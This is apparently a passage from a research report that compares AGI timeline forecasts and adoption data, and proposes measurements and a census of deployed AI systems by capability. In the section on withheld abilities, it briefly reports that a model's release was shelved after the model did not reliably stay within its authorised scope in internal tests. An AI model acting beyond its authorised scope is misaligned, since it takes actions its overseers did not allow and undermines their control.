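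The panel may be too cautious, at least about software. Its median forecast was that the longest software task any model could complete with 80% reliability would be 3.4 hours long by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Fast progress in programming is weaker evidence about the other occupations in the definition, where a program often can't check the answers.

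AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

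AI Impacts received responses from about 10% of the people it invited, and analysed 1,580 of those responses. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from. The respondents answered before reasoning models came into wide use, so they might give earlier dates today.

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has some of the earliest dates. On 26 July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", the second drawn from more than 1,800 forecasters. The first milestone requires passing a fixed set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, but a system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to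 hold a job.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than human-level ability, but the group expects it to speed up AI research and bring the broader milestones closer.

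The group's simplest method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until the automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and d is 5. The formula gives 21 months, or spring 2028 counting from August 2026. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo mentions 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With that figure, the formula gives 44 months, or spring 2030.

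His colleagues are less confident. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the group's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Regulation or voluntary delays would therefore mean later dates than the group publishes.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions a similar date, noting that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts concern work inside AI companies, where progress has been fastest.

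In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, frontier models will complete most such tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030.

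That forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 could both be right, although they look very different. Mertens and colleagues count an answer as a success if its quality is minimally sufficient, and they consider only tasks that a language model could attempt. An assistant whose reports meet that standard nine times out of ten is still far less capable than a professional at the 90th percentile.

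Definitions can even affect whether people think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but it shows that experts disagree even about whether such a system exists now.

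| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | An AI company would give up its human programmers before its AI ones | 2028, by the simple uplift method |
| Metaculus | Over 1,800 volunteers, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a robotics task | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
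| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, spring 2026 | Most panel members agree that a system on sale outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### The gap between tasks and occupations

None of these surveys asked what the typical AI system will be like. The closest thing to an answer seems to be the gap between AI Impacts' dates for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour. That gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and is 56 years in the newer one, which gives dates of 2042 and 2098. The wording doesn't support reading the gap as the time human-level AI will need to spread through the economy, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked both questions about feasibility, not adoption.

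A framing effect is a more likely explanation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about the results, notes that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations, so nobody had to give both dates and justify the gap between them. The occupations group also had to consider particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, while the tasks group had only the abstract phrase "every task".

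AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which an event would reach a certain probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move estimates for the same event by 10 to 15 years. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, says the 2023 survey is full of contradictions.

The gap has also shrunk quickly, which is another reason not to treat it as adoption time. In 2022 the two dates were about 104 years apart, and the gap nearly halved in less than three years. Researchers may have become somewhat more optimistic about adoption after ChatGPT appeared, but such a large change suggests that they never firmly believed in the date for occupations.

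One way to explain the gap between the answers to the two questions is to treat both as attempts to ask about the same event. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers and finds a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The gap then becomes part of a very wide range of dates for one event. This forecast still leaves out adoption, so estimating the time between the first such system and the typical one requires other evidence.

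### Adoption at the pace of institutions

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Researchers can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and perhaps wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades.

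Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many replaced a steam engine with a motor and left everything else in place. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned factories around electric power and changed how people worked in them. A company that gives each employee a chatbot and keeps all its old procedures may be making the same mistake.

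Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over many tasks, and much of people's work to become supervising AI. Their argument is about how fast this will happen. They do not defend the modest view itself, since on their account the typical system could eventually be very capable.

The main reply is that AI, unlike electric motors, doesn't need new factories, because it spreads through software that people already have. A company that uses an office suite, a web browser and a customer database can get a better model in all three without buying anything. OpenAI has changed the default model for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users at once.

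Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they needed technicians, security experts and special software, but that a human-level AI could do that work itself. It could connect itself to a customer's systems and plan the staff training as soon as the customer signed the contract.

Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than 10. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the computer did. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a long gap, though he notes that it has delayed even the driverless taxi company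 Waymo by only about five years.

He also expects AI that surpasses the top human experts in most fields within about four years of AGI. That is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so better systems would arrive while companies were still adopting the first human-level ones. A firm that waited ten years to adopt AI would probably install a recent model. If adoption is slow, the typical deployed system could therefore go from well below human level to well above it in a single upgrade.

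Both sides can be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on economic effects, which require companies to reorganise. The typical system can become more capable before that happens. If a bank gives a human-level assistant to staff who use it only to tidy up emails, the bank gains little, but the assistant is still a human-level system in use.

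### What firms have done so far

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of American firms, the share that say they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If that rate of 6 percentage points a year continues, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years.

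New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when most of the remaining non-users are reluctant. On the simplest such curve, the odds of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant factor each month. Over these eight months, they rose from 0.22 to 0.28. At that rate, half of firms would use AI after about three and a half years and 90% after about nine. Eight months of data is too little to tell which curve is right, but by both calculations, half of firms would use AI within years rather than decades.

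The Census figure counts a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot the same as an insurer that handles every claim with AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) gives a better idea of how extensively companies use AI. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The growth in agents supports those who expect AI to spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the lack of change in the profit measure if companies were installing agents faster than they were reorganising around them, although profits may also take time to respond.

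AI developers have moved much faster. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that it was more than 90% by November, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. An institution can evidently change how it does its central work in less than two years.

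These figures come from the companies, which benefit from presenting their products as useful. AI can also spread more easily there than almost anywhere else. Unlike hospitals or courts, the companies have staff who understand the models, tests that can check much of their code, and no outside body that has to approve each change.

Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most American firms could therefore be using a human-level system years before most of the world's firms are.

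Economists do not seem to expect AI to replace most workers by the middle of the century. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their forecasts of the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050. The median forecast is 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, compared with 62.6% in 2025. Even the 10th percentile forecast for rapid progress is 45.5%. These forecasts are only indirect evidence of how capable the typical system will be, since people might keep their jobs and work with systems more capable than they are.

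### Abilities that developers hold back

A developer may also have a human-level system and not sell it, or sell a version with some abilities switched off. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, but only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests at launch. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

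Astra is thus less capable as a deployed system than as a model, but this hardly affects whether the typical system is human-level. An ordinary adult can't break into a secure network either, and a system that refuses can still be excellent at tax returns and translation. Such restrictions would matter more if developers also withheld general abilities, such as working for weeks without supervision.

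The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so if the newer model is at least as capable as the shelved one, the delay for customers seems to have lasted only weeks.

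Human-level systems could face longer delays before release. A model that can plan a month ahead can do more damage if it exceeds its instructions, so a careful developer would test it for longer. Developers also have a commercial reason to wait. Chips are scarce, and a company that believes its new system can speed up its own research may earn more by using it for that than by renting it out. Competition weakens both reasons to wait, because a rival with a similar model can take the customers of a company that delays.

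### From the first system to the typical one

The date at which the typical system reaches human level can be written as a sum:

date = F + r + c + a

F is the year a developer first has a human-level system, and r is the delay before customers can buy it. The capability lag, c, is the time until a system cheap enough for ordinary use matches that first system. The last term, a, is the time until half of the systems in the chosen group have been upgraded or replaced. The table uses invented delays for three groups and two dates for the first system.

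| Group | Release delay | Capability lag | Adoption time | If the first system exists in 2030 | If it exists in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbots | 1 year | 1 year | 0 years | 2032 | 2052 |
| Office agents | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 2042 | 2062 |
| Home appliances with a general model | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years | 2040 | 2060 |

The adoption time for free chatbots is zero because the provider changes the model for everyone at once. For appliances it is six years, the median age of machines in use if owners keep them for 12 years. For office agents it is ten years, Alexander's median estimate of how long AI would take to do half of all knowledge work. That is a stricter test than being installed in half of all offices.

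The date of the first system matters most in this example, because changing it from 2030 to 2050 moves every result by 20 years. For offices and appliances, the longest delay after that is adoption. The capability lag makes little difference by comparison, as it has been about one to two years for models that run on consumer devices.

The largest source of uncertainty depends on the forecast used. The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for the first human-level system runs from 2039 to 2065, a range of 26 years. If adoption could take 3 to 20 years, its range is 17 years. The arrival date is therefore the most uncertain part for someone who trusts the institute's panel, but adoption time is for someone confident that human-level AI will exist by 2030. If the first system came in 2030 and adoption took 20 years, the typical office agent would reach human level in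 2052. A free chatbot would reach it in the same year if the first system came in 2050.

Adding the full release delay and capability lag to the institute's own date of 2050 would count part of the wait twice, because the institute's definition of AGI already requires a system to be on sale and limits its cost.

The sum also assumes that adoption starts only when a cheap human-level system is available. If software already installed can simply switch to a better model, companies will have done part of the work in advance. Let S be the year in which they began to adopt AI agents. The date is then the later of two:

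date = max(F + r + c, S + a)

Suppose that S is 2025 and adoption takes ten years, so that half of offices have suitable agents by 2035. If the first human-level system appears in 2030, a cheap version is ready in 2032, and the typical office agent reaches human level in 2035 instead of 2042. If the first system appears in 2050, every office that wants agents will already have had them for years, so the typical agent reaches human level when the cheap version is ready, in 2052 instead of 2062. The later human-level AI arrives, the more likely it is that adoption adds almost no delay.

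Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that a company can't transfer its trust from one model to the next so easily. An insurer that lets an agent draft letters has not worked out how to let it settle claims, and a more capable model doesn't resolve the legal questions. This is a good reason to expect new delays whenever companies give AI more authority, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep an old model for drafting when a new one does the job better at about the same price.

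Neither formula gives a date for narrow features such as face unlock, which don't have to become more general as models improve. If most installed systems continue to be features like these, the typical one will stay narrow whether the first human-level system arrives in 2030 or 2050.

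## What evidence would show which view is right?

The modest and capable views share many predictions. Both allow for superhuman systems and include narrow AI features in billions of phones and machines. Evidence can help choose between the views only where their predictions differ, such as on which systems will do most of the work and whether cheap ones will keep improving.

### How much a finding should count

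Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a finding should change someone's confidence:

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding on the capable view ÷ chance of the finding on the modest view)

Suppose someone thinks the capable and modest views are equally likely, and cloud companies then announce that most of their tokens go to systems as able as an ordinary adult. If this had a 60% chance under the capable view and a 20% chance under the modest view, it was three times as likely under the capable view. The odds are then 3 to 1 in favor of the capable view, a probability of 75%.

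The announcement leaves out self-hosted models, which people and companies run on their own machines. If most easy work has moved to small self-hosted models, the work left in the cloud would go mainly to strong models even if the modest view is right. Suppose this raises the chance of the announcement on the modest view from 20% to 46%. The ratio then falls from 3 to 0.60 / 0.46, or 1.3, and the probability of the capable view is 1.3 / 2.3, or about 57%. A rough estimate of self-hosted use could therefore be more useful than a precise count of cloud use.

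Several weak findings can add up to stronger evidence. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would together raise the probability from 50% to 69%. But if hidden self-hosting distorts all three in the same way, they are not independent, and the second and third add little.

The calculation also leaves out the middle outcome, in which the typical system is general but somewhat less able than a person. Suppose this outcome and the two views each start with a probability of one third, and the announcement is as likely under the middle outcome as under the capable view, perhaps because the companies' tests were too easy. The capable view then rises only to 43%, the same as the middle outcome, and the modest view falls to 14%.

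### Testing the systems people have

The most direct evidence would be a yearly test comparing ordinary adults with the default model in ChatGPT's free version and the best model that runs on a phone. No company would have to cooperate, since anyone can open a free account or buy the phone.

The test could have ten parts, such as planning a trip within a budget, finding the flaw in an argument and working out an unfamiliar game. In one part, lasting a week, participants would learn an invented office procedure, receive daily corrections and be scored on their last day's work. A system would pass this "adult test" if it did at least as well as the median adult on eight of the ten parts, including the week-long one. At ARC Prize's rate of about $130 a visit, three visits each by 500 adults would cost $195,000, although the week-long part and the staff would cost extra.

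The testers would have to use the chatbot as free users get it, with its normal settings and message limits. They would test the phone offline, because some phone features send difficult requests to a data centre. The questions would have to be new each year so that developers could not train on them.

If the capable view is right, both systems will pass within a few years of the first frontier model to do so. If the modest view is right, they will get better at quick questions but stay below the median adult on the other tasks, because users of free products don't need more or won't pay for it. The testers should also include a frontier model, because if even the best model fails the week-long part, the free chatbot's failure doesn't show whether providers and buyers would choose that ability if it were available.

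### Whether the lag grows

Epoch AI already publishes the scores needed to track the capability lag. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. A slight change over half a year is weak evidence of a trend, because any one model's lag is uncertain by at least two months either way.

Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are better to track than open-weight models in general, because the largest open-weight models need a data centre. In April 2026, the models that fit on a gaming card trailed the frontier by 12 to 14 months. By the end of 2029, that lag will have grown to about three years if they progress at half the frontier's speed, or about a year and a half if they progress at nine-tenths of its speed.

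The way lag is measured could hide a ceiling on small models' capability. For example, yaroslavvb found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 by counting from the release of the first closed model to score as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. If small models stopped improving, there would be no new high score to measure, and the last published lag would still look short. Measuring the best available small model every month avoids this, because the lag would then grow by a month for every month without improvement.

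Thresholds set in months are also safer than thresholds set in points, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 159.4 in the table Epoch AI published with its study of open-weight models to 161.7 in a later edition.

### Which systems do the work

Researchers would also have to measure how much each kind of system is used, in tokens and running time, because test scores don't show this. Three groups would be enough: narrow tools that can't take the adult test, general systems that fail it, and general systems that pass. It would support the modest view if the first two groups still accounted for most use long after systems that pass went on sale, and the capable view if the third group overtook them.

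Cloud companies have the figures for their own services, and Apple and Google can find out how often their phone features run. Nobody has a total for self-hosted models, although each company knows roughly what runs on its own servers.

Anthropic has published something close to a count by tier for its own products. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus, one of its most capable models, serves 54% of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code. Opus serves only 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. These figures seem to favour different views depending on the product, so a count has to cover many products to be good evidence about the typical system.

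A related measure is the share of tasks that the small model in a cascade passes on to the large one. This share should fall towards zero if buyers mostly want easy things done, and stay high if they hand over harder work as models improve. A falling share supports the modest view only if the small model still fails the adult test, because a small model that passes would itself be a human-level system. Companies that run routers and agent platforms have these figures. They should count tasks rather than tokens, since the large model tends to get the longer tasks.

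The most informative fact about a companion app is which model it runs on. The companies that make these apps know this, as do the developers that sell them access to models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public information to identify the model families behind 30 prominent AI agents. It found, for instance, that agents built with HubSpot's Breeze, a product for business customers, run only on OpenAI models. Researchers could do the same for companion apps and weight each app by its users' hours of conversation, so that a few popular apps count for more than hundreds of abandoned ones.

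### How long systems work without supervision

The amount of work a general system completes between human instructions, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it, is a better measure of autonomy than hours of operation alone, since a thermostat can run for years without supervision. If the modest view is right, that amount of work will stay at a few minutes for the typical system, whereas if the capable view is right, it will grow to a working day or more.

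Existing autonomy ratings measure how much a system does without the user's direction, not how capable it is. Staufer and colleagues use five levels, ranging from the user directing every step to the user only watching. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents, which click through websites for their users, are at levels 4 and 5. A browser agent that spends two minutes booking a table can therefore have the highest rating. Anthropic's scale, also from 1 to 5, rates how many decisions the user leaves to Claude.

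Autonomy depends on the product as well as the model. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Part of this difference comes from the stronger models used in Claude Code, but when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet model, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy. So a company could get longer stretches of unsupervised work from the same model by redesigning the product.

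Session length can also overstate how much work an agent does, because it includes waiting time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents inside Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. At that rate, an eight-hour session would contain about 96 minutes of work, perhaps in dozens of short stretches. Counts of running time also need to exclude waiting.

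### Proposed thresholds

The thresholds and dates in this table are this report's own proposals. A result between the two thresholds would fit the middle outcome better than either view.

| Observation | Date | Favours the capable view | Favours the modest view | Who can supply the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and running time of systems that pass the adult test, self-hosted use included | End of 2032 | Over 50% of both | Under 10% of both | Cloud companies, phone makers, companies with their own servers |
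| ChatGPT's free default on the adult test | End of 2030 | Passes | Fails, and not only on the week-long part | Anyone |
| Best phone model on the adult test, offline | End of 2032 | Passes | Fails, and not only on the week-long part | Anyone |
| Lag of models that fit on a gaming card | End of 2029 | 18 months or less | 36 months or more | Epoch AI |
| Share of cascade tasks that reach the large model | End of 2029 | Over 30%, or the small model passes the adult test | Under 5%, and the small model fails | Router and agent companies |
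| Models behind companions, weighted by hours of conversation | End of 2029 | Most hours on models at least as able as ChatGPT's free default | Most hours on models two or more years behind it | Companion makers and their suppliers |
| Median work completed between human instructions, weighted by running time | End of 2029 | Over 8 hours of skilled human work | Under 15 minutes | Agent developers |

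The three rows with dates after 2029 assume that a frontier model passes the adult test by the end of 2028. If the first pass comes later, their dates should be later by the same amount. Otherwise slow progress at the frontier, which is a separate prediction, would count as evidence for the modest view.

The rows are not equally important. The first measures the disputed fact itself, while the lag measures only one of its causes.

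### Findings that would not settle the matter

A near-perfect score by a frontier model on another difficult test would be weak evidence, because both views are compatible with very able frontier models. After GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, free ChatGPT users still got a cheaper model. A strong result on one test also doesn't rule out weaknesses elsewhere. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time. A frontier success is still slight evidence for the capable view, since developers can later copy the ability into cheap systems.

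Product launches are equally weak evidence, because a company can try an agent in one department and barely use it. In 2024 and 2025, developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Yet Stanford HAI found that the share deploying agents was still in single digits in nearly all business functions.

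A raw count of devices with an AI chip would not help. If both views gave a 95% chance that the count would reach 20 billion, and it did, someone who started at even odds between them should stay there. The number of phones able to run a good language model would be slightly more useful, but only a record of what those phones run, and for how long, would distinguish between the views.

### What existing projects measure

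Four projects come closest to tracking these observations. Anthropic's Economic Index has not had a new edition since June, and on 16 November 2026 Anthropic's dashboard still showed 26 June as its last update.

| Project | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index (Anthropic, June 2026) | What people use Claude for, how much they delegate, and how often two groups of products use Opus | Other companies' models; its token counts make no adjustment for which model did the work |
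| AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) | 45 facts about each of 30 agents, from public information | Amount of use, narrow agents and companies' internal agents; the researchers ran no tests |
| AI Index (Stanford HAI, April 2026) | Adoption, test results, investment and public opinion | Its main adoption figures don't separate weak systems from strong ones |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, updated through 2026) | Ability and release dates of models, including very cheap ones | How much people use each model; narrow tools |

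Few projects measure both how capable AI models are and how much they are used, but combining data from two projects would give a first approximation. Someone with the OpenRouter records that Aubakirova and colleagues used could match each model to its Epoch AI score and calculate the share of tokens in each capability tier. The result would still over-represent developers and miss models running on phones and private servers, but it would include proprietary models, which the study's sorting by size left out.

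Changes over time need careful interpretation when an AI model does the grading. In an earlier edition of the Economic Index, published in January, Anthropic (2026) measured features such as task complexity, autonomy and success by asking Claude questions about anonymised conversations. If a newer Claude model grades more generously, measured autonomy could rise even if people's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic could check this by having the new model regrade a sample of old conversations.

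Surveys avoid that problem but have others. Stanford HAI puts organisational adoption of AI at 88%, while the Census Bureau puts adoption by American firms at 22%, presumably because the surveys cover different kinds of organisations and use different questions. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) argue in *CIRCLE* that surveys of executives are more likely to capture what executives expect and the story they want to tell than actual changes in how a company works.

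Companies have also become less open. ComplexDiscovery reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. How models are used after release was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

### A census of deployed systems

The missing evidence is a census of deployed AI systems by ability. For a random sample of systems, from face-unlock features to office agents, it would record the model and its version, where it runs, whether it is narrow or general, how long it computes, how many tokens it processes and how much work it does between human instructions. Researchers would then give some of the general systems the adult test, with the tools and settings their users have, since a model's published score doesn't reflect these. Schwartz and colleagues similarly argue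 for studying AI where people use it, but warn that many teams would lack the resources to do so alone.

Double counting would be the first technical problem. A message to a companion app might pass through OpenRouter to a model developer, and all three companies could report the same tokens. The census could avoid this by counting tokens only where the model runs and asking the app's maker what kind of system used them. Websites can't do the counting instead, because only seven of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index have stable public identifiers that websites could recognise, and six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

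Self-hosted use is harder to measure. Epoch AI has estimated the world's capacity for inference, and subtracting the computing that cloud companies report would give an upper limit on the rest. That limit would not narrow the estimate of tokens much, because small models need less computing per token. If reporting companies accounted for 70% of the computing, and the other 30% ran small models that need a twentieth as much computing per token, that 30% would produce almost 90% of all tokens. The census would therefore also have to survey companies about their own servers.

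The main commercial obstacle is that these figures are valuable to competitors. A chatbot company that disclosed how often it uses its cheapest model would reveal much about its costs, and some customers might feel cheated. Companies do disclose sensitive figures when they need to. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, which shows that the value of the company's own Claude use, at customer prices, passed its monthly staff costs excluding stock awards in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. It depends on both the amount of use and the price of the models, so it can't replace a count by tier, but it shows that a company can keep usage records and publish totals from them.

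Privacy is a smaller obstacle for the basic count, because researchers can count tokens by model without reading anyone's messages, as OpenRouter's records show. Measuring how much work a system does unsupervised is more intrusive, since someone or something has to examine the task. Phones could protect privacy with randomised response, which survey researchers developed for embarrassing questions. Suppose the question is whether the phone's own language model ran for more than a minute today. Each phone tosses a virtual coin, sends the true answer on heads, and sends a random yes or no on tails. If 40% of the phones send yes, the true share is 2 × 40% − 50% = 30%. With a million phones, the error would be about 0.2 percentage points, and nobody could tell whether a particular phone's answer was true.

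A national statistics office would be a natural organiser, because it can often require companies to answer and must keep their answers confidential. But such offices usually withhold a total if one or two companies account for most of it, since competitors could work out those companies' figures. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the office might be unable to publish many of the most useful totals. Combining all products into three broad tiers would help, but a single company might still account for most of the top tier in the first years after a system passed the adult test. The office would then need that company's consent to publish the top tier's total, which matters most to the dispute.
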